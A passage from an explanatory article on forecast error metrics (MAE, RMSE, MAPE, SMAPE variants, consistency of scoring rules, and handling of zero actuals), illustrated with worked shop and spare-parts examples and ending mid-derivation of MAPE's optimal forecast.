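# Error metrics for point forecasts: MAPE, SMAPE, NRMSE, R² and explained variance, and how they fail

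## Forecast errors, scale and the forecast each average rewards

A point forecast is a single-number prediction of a future value, such as next month's sales or tomorrow's peak electricity demand. The forecast error is the difference between the actual value and the forecast, and an error metric summarises a set of errors as one number. Companies use error metrics to choose between forecasting methods, statisticians use them to tune models, and organisers of forecasting competitions use them to rank entrants.

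The simplest metrics, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), measure error in the units of the data. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and its "symmetric" variant (SMAPE) average percentage errors instead. The normalised RMSE (NRMSE) divides the RMSE by some measure of the data's size or spread, while R² and explained variance compare the errors with the variation in the data. Two of these metrics can easily rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders, often because they have different ideal forecasts, even for a forecaster who knows the probability of every outcome.

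### Errors, bias and the test period

In this section, y is the observed value and f is the point forecast. The forecast error is y − f, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) use this convention in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, instead subtracts demand from the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. The choice doesn't affect metrics based on absolute or squared errors, but it reverses the sign of bias, which is the average signed error. A bias of +3 means that forecasts were too low on average under the first convention and too high under the second.

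A low error on data the forecaster has already seen proves little, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the data it was fitted to almost perfectly. Analysts therefore hold back a stretch of data, the test period, and use it only for scoring. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways of doing this. With a fixed origin, the forecaster forecasts the whole test period from a single date. With a rolling origin, the date moves forward, each new actual value is added to the known data, and the forecaster forecasts again. A rolling origin gives more errors to average but also more chances for future information to leak into the model.

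Any score also needs a benchmark. The usual one is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value or, for seasonal data, the value from one season earlier, such as last December's value for this December. This forecast can be surprisingly hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise averaging zero, no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that stock market data and wind speeds are close to random walks. On such series, a sophisticated model's forecasts tend to lag behind the actual values much as the naive forecast does.

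### MAE and RMSE on six values

Suppose a shop sells 10, 12, 8, 14, 1 and 9 cases of a drink in six successive weeks, an average of 9 per week. Forecast A is 9 every week. Forecast B is 1 every week. Forecast C is always the actual sales plus 3. Nobody could produce Forecast C in advance, but it isolates one kind of fault, a constant overestimate, because it follows every rise and fall exactly.

| Week | Actual | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
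|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 11 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | 13 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | −8 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 8 | −3 |

With n errors, the three basic averages are:

- MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − f|
- MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − f)²
- RMSE = √MSE

For A, the absolute errors sum to 18, which gives an MAE of 3. The squared errors sum to 100, so the MSE is 16.67 and the RMSE is 4.08.

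| Forecast | Bias | MAE | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 9 | 0 | 3 | 16.67 | 4.08 |
| B: always 1 | 8 | 8 | 80.67 | 8.98 |
| C: actual plus 3 | −3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

B does badly in every column. A and C have the same MAE, but C has a clearly lower RMSE. The difference comes from week 5, when sales fell to 1 and A missed by 8. That week accounts for 8 of the 18 points in A's total absolute error but 64 of the 100 in its total squared error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the RMSE is never below the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size, as with C.

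The MSE also equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. For A that is 0 + 16.67, for B it is 64 + 16.67, and for C it is 9 + 0. A and B have the same error variance because both are constant forecasts, and they differ only in bias. C's entire MSE comes from bias, so subtracting 3 from each of its forecasts would make them perfect. A has zero bias because its positive and negative errors cancel, so zero bias doesn't mean that a forecast is accurate.

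Applied to the same weeks, the naive forecast gives 10 for week 2, 12 for week 3 and so on. Its MAE over weeks 2 to 6 is 6.6, compared with 3.4 for A. Repeating the last value works poorly when sales fluctuate around a steady level, as they do here.

### The trouble with units

Each case holds twelve bottles. Measuring sales in bottles instead of cases doesn't make the forecasts any better or worse, but it raises A's MAE to 36, its RMSE to 49.0 and its MSE, which grows with the square of the conversion factor, to 2,400. An MAE of 36 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units and how large sales usually are. The change of units doesn't affect the ranking of forecasts for a single series, because it multiplies all their scores on a given metric by the same factor.

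MAE can mislead when it is averaged over several series. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain, and a second outlet sells a hundred times as much. One method has an MAE of 3 at the small shop and 310 at the large one, while a rival has 8 and 300. The rival has the lower simple average, 154 against 156.5, because its error is about 3% lower at the large outlet, even though it is nearly three times as high at the small one.

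In the M-competition, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series and published the results in 1982. Arnold Zellner argued in 1986 that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate because its RMSE was the lowest. Chris Chatfield went back to the data in 1988 and showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little influence, as Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also attributed good performance on MSE in the competition to a small number of series and to the effects of scale.

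Armstrong and Collopy also measured how unstable such rankings are. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition, divided each set into five subsamples, and ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods within every subsample. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE, where 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated that, for annual forecasts one year ahead, RMSE would need 170 series to match the statistical significance that 18 series give when the measure is how often a method beats the naive forecast. Scale probably accounts for much of RMSE's instability, but squaring may also contribute, since RMSE was the only one of the six measures that squares the errors. The study did not include MAE, so it cannot separate the two effects.

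So people look for a number without units. They can divide each error by the actual value, which gives a percentage, or divide the average error by the size or spread of the data, or by the error of a simple benchmark. Businesses took to percentages. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) compares surveys of which measures people used. In 1982, 9% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and 27% used the squared error. In three later surveys, from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% used the percentage error and no more than 10% used the squared error. The surveys reached different people, so they show the direction of the shift more reliably than its size. Squared error remained more common in academic journals. Of 32 forecasting articles in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 used it and 8 used percentage errors.

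Sometimes, though, the user needs an error in the units of the data. Armstrong and Collopy criticize RMSE but concede that it is closer than percentages to what decision makers care about, because the losses from a bad inventory forecast come in dollars of surplus stock and missed sales. A chain that wants to cut its total waste has good reason to let the large outlet count for more, but it should not report the result as though it described the typical shop.

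No known way of scaling errors by division works for every series. Hewamalage and colleagues call it "next to impossible" to design one that handles every kind of trend, jump, outlier and run of zeros. They say this is why there are so many metrics, since each new one fixes a fault in an older one but has faults of its own.

### One number out of many possible ones

Whatever the units, and even for a single series, a forecaster has to choose which number to report. A predictive distribution describes her uncertainty about the future by assigning a probability to each possible outcome. A point forecast reduces that distribution to a single value. There is more than one way to do this, and the right one depends on how the forecast will be scored.

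A garage wants to forecast next week's sales of a certain tyre. It expects to sell 2 with probability 40%, 4 with probability 30%, 6 with probability 20%, and 40 with probability 10%. Sales reach 40 only if a taxi company renews its fleet that week. The distribution is skewed, with a long tail on the high side. Its mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.2. Its median is 4, because the probability of selling 2 is 40% and the probability of selling 4 or fewer is 70%, which passes the halfway point. The most likely outcome is 2.

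| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (most likely value) | 5.20 | 148.80 |
| 4 (median) | **4.80** | 132.00 |
| 7.2 (mean) | 6.56 | **121.76** |

Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. This holds for any distribution in which those expected errors are finite.

For squared error, call the mean μ and split the error into two pieces, y − f = (y − μ) + (μ − f). Squaring this and taking the expected value E over the predictive distribution gives

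E(y − f)² = E(y − μ)² + 2(μ − f) E(y − μ) + (μ − f)².

The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. This leaves the variance of y, which doesn't depend on the forecast, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The sum is smallest when f = μ. In the tyre example, the variance is 121.76 and a forecast of 4 adds (7.2 − 4)² = 10.24, which gives the 132.00 in the table. Taking a square root preserves order, so the same forecast also minimises RMSE.

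Raising the forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every outcome at or below the forecast, and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above. The expected error therefore falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, and rises once more than half lies at or below it, so it is lowest at the median. Between 2 and 4 tyres, 40% of the probability is below and 60% above, so each extra tyre lowers the expected error by 0.2, from 5.2 down to 4.8. Between 4 and 6, the split is 70 to 30, and each extra tyre adds 0.4. How far the outcomes lie from the forecast doesn't affect this result. If the taxi company bought 100 tyres instead of 40, the mean would rise to 13.2 and the median would stay at 4.

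Whether the mean or the median is the better forecast depends on its use. The median, 4 tyres, is better for getting close in an ordinary week, since the mean, 7.2, is too high nine weeks out of ten. A garage planning its yearly total needs the mean, because a forecast of 4 has a bias of +3.2. Adding up 52 such forecasts would lead the garage to budget for 208 tyres when it should expect about 374.

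The mean and median of a symmetric distribution coincide, so the same forecast is best under MAE and MSE. They can also coincide when the distribution is asymmetric, although *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* says that the best forecasts under MAE and MSE are the same only if it is symmetric. The shop's six sales figures, treated as equally likely outcomes, are asymmetric, but their mean is 9 and any number from 9 to 10 is a median. Forecast A is therefore the best constant forecast under both MAE and RMSE. The paper's warning still holds in practice, because the mean and median tend to be further apart when the distribution is more skewed.

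The difference can become absurd for intermittent series, in which many values are exactly zero. Suppose a spare part sells nothing on six days out of ten and 5 units on each of the other four. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. Always forecasting zero has an expected absolute error of 2.0, against 2.4 for forecasting the mean, so a system that selects by MAE would choose the zero forecast, which means never stocking the part. RMSE reverses the order, with 3.16 for zero and 2.45 for the mean. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) warns that a zero forecast will "always" be among the most accurate for intermittent demand under MAE. Zero is the best constant forecast under MAE only if at least half of the values are zero, but many spare-parts series meet that condition.

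The same post points out that this applies to evaluating a model as well as fitting it, which is often misunderstood. Choosing the method with the lowest MAE means choosing the one whose forecasts lie closest to the median, intentionally or not. Hewamalage and colleagues report machine-learning papers that overlook this, in which the new method is trained on absolute error, the competing methods are trained on squared error, and all are compared by MAE. Part of the new method's advantage may come only from being trained on the error used in the comparison.

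The ideal forecast depends on the error measure. In the review *Forecasting*, by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), a subsection by Stephan Kolassa lists the mean for MSE, the median for MAE, a reweighted median for MAPE, and an unnamed quantity for SMAPE that must be found by numerical search. Kolassa's commentary on a later forecasting competition states the same point in its title, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020).

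### Gneiting's case for announcing the score

If the best forecast depends on the score, asking people for a forecast and choosing the score afterwards is unfair to them and misleads everyone else. Tilmann Gneiting, a statistician then at Heidelberg, developed this argument into a general theory, which he introduced with a simulated contest that a knowledgeable forecaster loses.

Gneiting compared three forecasters of a volatile daily asset value, Y, over 100,000 days. Each day, Y is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ². That day's σ² is 0.20 times the previous day's Y, plus 0.75 times the previous day's σ², plus 0.05, and it averages 1 over the long run. The statistician knows this whole mechanism and the current σ², and forecasts the true mean of that day's distribution of Y, which is σ². The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts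 0.05. Gneiting scored them with four common measures, including the relative error, which divides the error by the forecast, whereas the percentage error divides it by the actual value.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
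| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are ratios, so 1.00 means an error of 100%. Among the first three forecasters, the statistician comes first only under squared error. The forecaster who always predicts 0.05 beats her narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist comes first under relative error because it divides by the forecast, and his forecasts are inflated.

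The statistician knew the distribution but announced its mean, σ², which is the wrong forecast for absolute error. The square of a normal variable is heavily skewed and falls below its mean about 68% of the time, so her forecast is usually too high. The median is only 0.455σ². The fourth row belongs to Mr. Bayes, who has the same information as the statistician but also knows which score will be used. He announces σ² for squared error, 0.455σ² for absolute error, 2.366σ² for relative error and almost zero (0.0000000001) for percentage error. He does at least as well as every other forecaster in every column. The pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error only because a bad guess at the median happened to score slightly better than the exact mean.

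From this Gneiting concludes that requesting "some" forecast and applying "some" score is not a meaningful exercise. Whoever commissions the forecast has two ways out. One is to announce the score beforehand and let forecasters optimise for it. The other is to tell them which feature of their distribution to report, say the mean, the median or the value that the outcome will exceed one time in ten, and then to use a score that fits. The term for fit is consistency. A score S(f, y) is consistent for a feature T if, whatever the distribution, reporting T gives an expected score at least as low as reporting anything else:

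E S(T, y) ≤ E S(f, y) for every possible forecast f.

The score is strictly consistent if T is the only forecast that minimizes the expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean as long as the variance is finite. Absolute error is consistent for the median but not for the mean, which is why the statistician scored poorly under it.

Specifying the feature to be forecast narrows the choice of score but does not determine it. Under mild conditions, the scores consistent for the mean are those of the form φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f), where φ is any convex function and φ′ its slope. Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error, and other choices of φ give other scores. Some features have no consistent score, including conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the outcomes within the worst few per cent of cases. No average score can reliably rank competing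 forecasts of it.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the same repair to simulated forecasts of the time until an event. Absolute error is the wrong score for forecasts of the mean, but it ranks the forecasters in the expected order once they report medians, with errors of 0.686 for the well-informed forecaster, 1.335 for the moderately informed one and 1.939 for the poorly informed one.

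More than twenty years before Gneiting's article, *Forecasting and loss functions* argued that a single forecast has too many users to be matched to each one's loss function, and that there was little evidence that matching would change which methods perform best. The point about many users is fair, but it is a stronger argument against relying on a single number than against stating what that number means. How much matching alters a ranking depends on the data. On nearly symmetric series, the mean and the median are so close that matching hardly matters, whereas Gneiting chose a distribution skewed enough to make it matter a great deal. Spare-parts demand, daily shop sales and financial volatility look more like his example than like a bell curve.

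The usual advice to practitioners is to report several measures at once, but not everyone agrees. Kolassa, in the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, holds that it "usually makes no sense" to score one point forecast with several measures. Gneiting accepts several measures provided that all are consistent for the same feature. A table that lists MAE, RMSE and MAPE for the same forecasts does not meet this condition whenever the data are skewed, because no single forecast can be the best for all three. For competitions, Gneiting recommends telling entrants the score in advance and, if there are several scores with different ideal forecasts, letting each entrant submit a different number for each. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) still starts with the order he proposed, feature first and score second, and settles on the mean before it considers any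 measure of accuracy.

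## MAPE when actual values are zero or close to zero

The percentage measure that so many businesses adopted is the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |y − f| / |y|

MAPE divides each absolute error by the size of the corresponding actual value and averages the results. Measuring a shop's sales in bottles instead of twelve-bottle cases multiplies every error and every actual value by twelve, so MAPE stays the same. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that most textbooks recommended MAPE and that it was the main measure in the M-competition. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, attribute its lasting popularity to "superficial simplicity".

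Here are the percentage errors for the shop's six weeks. As before, A always forecasts 9 cases, B always forecasts 1, and C always forecasts 3 too many.

| Week | Actual | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 25.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 14 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 800.0% | 0.0% | 300.0% |
| 6 | 9 | 0.0% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
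| **MAPE** | | **147.2%** | **75.2%** | **74.5%** |

Forecast B has by far the worst bias, MAE and RMSE, but its MAPE is about half of A's and close to C's.

### One slow week

Written as ratios, A's six percentage errors add up to 8.83, and week 5 accounts for 8.0 of that (91%). Week 5 made up 64% of A's total squared error, so MAPE depends on this one week even more than RMSE does. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, whereas MAPE gives extra weight to errors in weeks with small actual values. A miss of one case is a 100% error in week 5 and about a 7% error in week 4.

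B does well because its forecast happens to be right in week 5, which affects MAPE the most. Without that week, A's MAPE falls to 16.6% and C's to 29.5%, while B's rises to 90.2%.

This gets worse as the actual value gets smaller. If the shop had sold half a case in week 5, A's MAPE would be 297%. If it had sold a single bottle, A's MAPE would be 1,797%, although its MAE would only have risen from 3 to 3.15.

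### An actual value of exactly zero

If the shop sells nothing in week 5, the formula divides by zero. Any positive forecast then has an infinite percentage error, and a perfect forecast of zero has a percentage error of 0/0, which is undefined. Kolassa points out in *Shortcomings of the MAPE* that one such week leaves the whole average undefined, however good the forecasts for the other weeks were.

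Zeros are common in ordinary data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* tested the measures then in use on three real series. Two of the series, monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers and monthly log returns on Walt Disney shares, contained exact zeros. The returns also included negative values.

### Scales without a true zero

A percentage error only makes sense if zero on the scale means "none", as it does for sales. Zero degrees Celsius is just the freezing point of water. If the actual temperature is 2°C, an error of one degree Celsius is 50%, but the same error is 5.1% in Fahrenheit and 0.36% in kelvin, where the actual value is about 275.

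The choice of temperature scale can change which forecaster has the lower MAPE. Suppose the temperature is 2°C on one day and 20°C on another. Forecaster A misses by 1 degree and then by 5, while forecaster B misses by 2 degrees and then by 1. A has the lower MAPE in Celsius, 37.5% against 52.5%, but B has the lower MAPE in kelvin, 0.53% against 1.03%.

This fault can occur even when no readings are near zero, so avoiding division by small values can't fix it. Kolassa advises against using MAPE for temperatures. The same applies to water levels measured from an arbitrary reference height.

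### Leaving out the zeros

Many commercial forecasting packages report a MAPE for series that contain zeros by excluding every period with a zero actual value, according to Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*. Kolassa objects that excluding these periods treats forecasts of 100 and 1,000 as equally good when the actual value is zero, even though the consequences may be very different.

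A simulation by Prestwich and colleagues shows how leaving out the zero periods can favour the worse forecast. In each period, a product had a 20% chance of selling, nearly always a single unit, so true mean demand was about 0.2 units per period. The simulation compared exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of the latest actual value and the previous forecast, with Croston's method, which was designed for intermittent series and smooths the size of sales and the gaps between them separately. Both methods were tuned separately for each error measure. With the zero periods left out, exponential smoothing had a slightly lower MAPE, 79.8% against 80.1%. Yet its forecasts were on average more than twice as far from the true mean demand, 0.074 units against 0.032. A constant forecast of 1 would have had a lower MAPE than either method, close to 0%, while overstating mean demand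 fivefold.

Prestwich and colleagues call a measure unreliable if it fails to rank Croston's method above exponential smoothing, and both above a permanent forecast of zero. This ranking is an assumption based on what practitioners prefer. MAPE without the zero periods failed the test on two of the five demand patterns they tabulated. In one of those two, sales came in streaks, and exponential smoothing may have been the better method because it reacts to a streak. It also had the lowest squared error on that pattern.

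### Adding a constant to the divisor, or setting a floor

Machine learning libraries usually keep periods with actual values of zero and set a tiny minimum for the divisor. The formula in TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* divides by the larger of |y| and a small constant ε. The documentation of scikit-learn's *mean_absolute_percentage_error* gives an example with actual values of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The errors for the three nonzero values are 20%, 0% and 14%, but because of the forecast of 0.1 for the zero value, the function returns 112,589,990,684,262.48, as a ratio rather than a percentage.

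This result implies a floor of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Posit's *Computes mean absolute percentage error between y_true and y_pred* gives a default floor of 10⁻⁷ for Keras, another machine-learning library. With that floor, the same four forecasts would produce a ratio of about 250,000. The two results differ by a factor of 450 million only because the floors differ.

A person who sees an absurdly large score can tell that something is wrong. The danger is greater in automatic model selection, where a program picks the lowest score without anyone looking at it. If the shop had sold nothing in week 5 and the three forecasts for that week were 9, 1 and 3, their scores would be in the ratio 9 to 1 to 3, regardless of their errors in the other five weeks.

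A larger constant gives scores that look more normal. An analyst might add 1 to every divisor, for instance, but the score then depends on the units. For a week with no sales, a forecast of 3 cases has an error of 300%, and the same forecast expressed as 36 bottles has an error of 3,600%. If the constant is much larger than the data, all the divisors become nearly equal and the measure ranks forecasts the way MAE does, so it no longer measures percentage error in any useful sense.

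### Capping the error and the arctangent version

Another option is to cap the percentage error for each period. In the shop example, a weekly cap of 100% gives A the best score, 30.5%, followed by C with 41.2% and B with 75.2%. With a cap of 500%, A comes last with 97.2%, while B and C keep their original scores of 75.2% and 74.5%. A ranks first with any cap below about 364% and last with any cap above about 368%, and the right cap can't be determined from the data.

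Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed a smoother limit. Draw a right triangle with a base of length |y| and a height of |y − f|. The percentage error is the slope of the long side, and their measure uses the angle of that slope instead:

MAAPE = (1/n) Σ arctan(|y − f| / |y|)

As the actual value shrinks towards zero, the slope goes to infinity, but the angle only approaches a right angle, π/2 radians (about 1.57). The shop's forecasts score 0.38 for A, 0.45 for C and 0.61 for B. A zero actual value with a positive forecast now has a finite error, but 0/0 is still undefined, so the user has to set the error for a correct forecast of zero to zero separately.

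The drawback of the arctangent measure is that bad and catastrophic forecasts get nearly the same score. An error of ten times the actual value scores 1.47, and an error of a thousand times scores 1.57. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios encountered this problem in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, where they fitted forecasting models to the first 95 weeks of 6,000 series of weekly product sales and tested them on the last 8. One model, Holt-Winters, is a form of exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality. Its MAE in the test weeks was 231 when it was fitted by squared error and about 81,200 when it was fitted by the arctangent measure, mostly because some forecasts were wildly wrong. The two versions had similar arctangent scores, 0.614 and 0.638.

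The measure is also hard to use for fitting because the arctangent curve flattens at the top, so reducing an enormous error to a very large one barely improves the score. Vanegas Arias and colleagues were promoting their own loss function, and their results contradict those of Kim and Kim, who found that Holt-Winters was the best model. They suggest that the earlier study may have had too few series for the rare, extreme failures to show up. Even so, the gap between 231 and 81,200 justifies reporting an error in the units of the data alongside the arctangent score.

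### A separate penalty for zeros

Statisticians working on Bayesian forecasting, which produces a full predictive distribution, have instead given zeros their own formula. Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, predicted what individual households would buy at a supermarket each week. Most households don't buy a given item in most weeks, so their data were full of zeros. They used a zero-adjusted percentage error (ZAPE):

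- If y > 0, the error is |y − f| / y, as in MAPE.
- If y = 0, the error is f / (1 + f).

For a week with zero sales, a forecast of zero therefore has an error of 0%, a forecast of 1 has an error of 50%, and the error stays below 100% however high the forecast is. This keeps every period in the average and gives a sensible value to a correct forecast of zero. But Kolassa's complaint about forecasts of 100 and 1,000 applies again almost in full, since their errors are 99.0% and 99.9%. The effect of the "1" in the formula also depends on the units.

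Yanchenko and colleagues reported MAPE for the non-zero weeks and ZAPE for all weeks. For households with moderate spending, they compared three models of weekly spending on a product category. The best model's median error was 0.41 by MAPE and 0.49 by ZAPE, and the worst model's was 0.53 and 0.68. Counting the zero weeks raised the errors without changing the order of the models. The best model was likely to stay ahead however zeros were treated, because in this comparison it was given the household's total spending in the shop that week.

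### The best forecast changes too

Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, argues that the treatment of zeros changes the optimal forecast as well as the score. He adds that changes in forecasting are making MAPE's old faults more serious. One likely reason is that companies now forecast single products by shop and by day, where zeros are much more common than in company-wide totals.

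A spare part sells 5 units on six days out of ten and none on the other four, so the mean is 3. The table shows how large the effect can be, giving the expected score for three constant forecasts with the best in bold. When the forecast and actual sales are both zero, the error counts as zero.

| Treatment of zeros | Always 0 | Always 3 | Always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out zero days | 100% | 40% | **0%** |
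| Floor the divisor at 10⁻⁷ | **60%** | 1.2 billion % | 2 billion % |
| Add 1 to every divisor | **50%** | 140% | 200% |
| Cap each error at 100% | 60% | 64% | **40%** |
| Arctangent version (radians) | **0.47** | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Zero-adjusted loss | 60% | 54% | **33%** |

The forecast with the lowest MAPE is either 0 or 5, depending on how zeros are treated, and never the mean. A stock system that ordered the forecast amount would either never stock the part or order 50 units for every 30 it sold. A default setting in the software could determine which.

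With a tiny floor ε on the denominator, a forecast of zero almost always minimises the expected MAPE. Suppose sales come in whole units and the chance of selling nothing on a given day is p. Each unit added to a forecast of zero adds p/ε to the expected error from days without sales and removes at most 1 from days with sales. Zero is optimal whenever p is at least as large as ε. With a floor of 10⁻⁷, a one-in-ten-million chance of a day without sales is enough to make zero the optimal forecast. MAPE tends to favour low forecasts even when every actual value is positive, but the effect is much more extreme here.

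### Rules in recent work

Three papers from 2026 use different rules. *HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates MAPE on every actual value that isn't exactly zero, without adding a constant. This avoids division by zero and lets other researchers reproduce the number, but it ignores errors in zero periods and keeps the huge percentages that come from values just above zero.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests forecasting models on data as they arrive, reports MAPE only when the actual values stay well away from zero. This is a better safeguard against extreme percentages, but it doesn't solve the problem of scales with an arbitrary zero, and the benchmark includes temperatures and water levels. Of the eleven earlier benchmarks it lists, two use MAPE and six use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides errors by those of a naive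 forecast on earlier data.

In *Phorecaster 365*, a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) consider MAPE unsuitable when actual values are zero or near zero. Where a score is undefined, they want the report to state which data are affected and not to replace the zero with an arbitrary constant. This is the most informative of the three rules, because a reader can see how much of the data the score covers. Their own test did not apply the rule, because the 10,950 synthetic daily records all had sales between 16 and 268 units.

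### Electricity prices and electricity demand

MAPE works particularly badly for wholesale electricity prices, which can be zero or negative. Researchers have stopped taking logarithms of these prices for the same reason, as Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*. If the forecast is €40 per megawatt-hour, the error is 20% when the actual price is €50 and 7,900% when it is €0.50. Weisstein, in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, warns against using MAPE on data with mixed signs. When the price is −€5, forecasts of €5 and −€15 both have an error of 200%, although only the second correctly predicts that producers will have to pay to get rid of their power. The financial cost of a forecast error usually depends on its size in euros, so a €2 error usually costs the same whether the price is €1 or €100.

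Zhang and colleagues compared eleven models on electricity prices. TFT had the lowest MAPE, 0.333, against 0.344 for their own model, HopFormer. On MASE, TFT came eighth, with 0.737 against HopFormer's 0.524. Prices close to zero may explain much of this disagreement, but so may MAPE's bias toward low forecasts, and we can't separate the two effects using only the published averages.

MAPE is much safer for total demand on a regional grid. Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, compared ten models of daily demand, which ranged from about 225,000 to just over 500,000 megawatt-hours. Demand has a true zero but never came near it. An error of a given size therefore adds only a little more than twice as much to MAPE on the day with the lowest demand as on the day with the highest, compared with 14 times as much in the shop's six weeks.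 The best model had a MAPE of 1.87%. MAPE and RMSE ranked the ten models in the same order, except that the third and fourth swapped places.

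## Why MAPE favours forecasts that are too low

The shop's Forecast B, which always predicts the sales of the worst week, has a MAPE of 75.2%, about half that of a forecast that always predicts the average. No other constant forecast has a lower MAPE on those six weeks. The single slow week makes the effect extreme, but MAPE also favours low forecasts when no actual value is unusual, as with the rolls of a die.

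### Two meanings of symmetry

Some researchers call MAPE asymmetric and others call it symmetric. Both are right, because they have different tests in mind.

MAPE gives a different error when the actual value and the forecast are swapped. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 50/150, or 33%. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, the error is 50/100, or 50%.

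The other test keeps the actual value fixed and compares forecasts the same distance above and below it. With an actual value of 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%, so MAPE passes. MAE passes both tests.

Also, if forecasts can't be negative, a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100%, while one that is too high has no maximum error. A forecast of zero for every period therefore scores 100% on positive data, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it beats any method with a higher MAPE. It would beat the shop's Forecast A, which scored 147.2%.

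This limit can't fully explain MAPE's bias, although it is often given as the reason, because MAE has a similar limit. If the shop sells 10 cases, a non-negative forecast can be at most 10 cases too low but any amount too high. Even so, the forecast that minimises expected MAE is the median.

### Forty years of dispute

J. Scott Armstrong was the first to raise the argument, as far as Rob Hyndman knows (*Errors on percentage errors*, a blog post). Armstrong wrote in 1985 that MAPE has "a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". In 1992, Armstrong and Collopy wrote that MAPE penalises forecasts above the actual value more heavily, and gave as an example the 100% limit on errors from low forecasts. Spyros Makridakis claimed in 1993 that equal errors produce larger percentage errors above the actual value than below it. His example swaps 150 and 100 as the forecast and actual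 values, so it changes the actual value as well as the direction of the error. Goodwin and Lawton showed in 1999 that the claim is false when the actual value stays the same.

Hyndman and Koehler got the direction wrong in their 2006 paper, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily, but under the paper's own convention a positive error means the forecast was too low. Hyndman admits in the blog post that they had it "the wrong way around", and says they were probably thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. He reviewed the history again in *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025), written for an applied forecasting journal.

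MAPE favours low forecasts however symmetry is defined. Hyndman doesn't find the debate over symmetry particularly useful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem, and that is reasonable when the question is only whether to call a metric symmetric.

### Where the bias comes from

Suppose sales will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability. Forecasts of 50, 100 and 150 all have an expected absolute error of 50, but their expected percentage errors differ. A forecast of 50 has a percentage error of 0% if sales are 50 and 67% if they are 150, an average of 33%. A forecast of 100 has errors of 100% and 33%, an average of 67%. A forecast of 150 has errors of 200% and 0%, an average of 100%.

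The forecaster has to choose a number before she knows the actual value. Her forecast will be too high when the actual value turns out to be small, and MAPE then divides the error by that small value. Forecasts that are too high therefore tend to have larger percentage errors.

The same reasoning gives the optimal forecast. If each positive outcome y has probability p, the expected percentage error, written as a ratio, is

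Σ p |y − f| / y.

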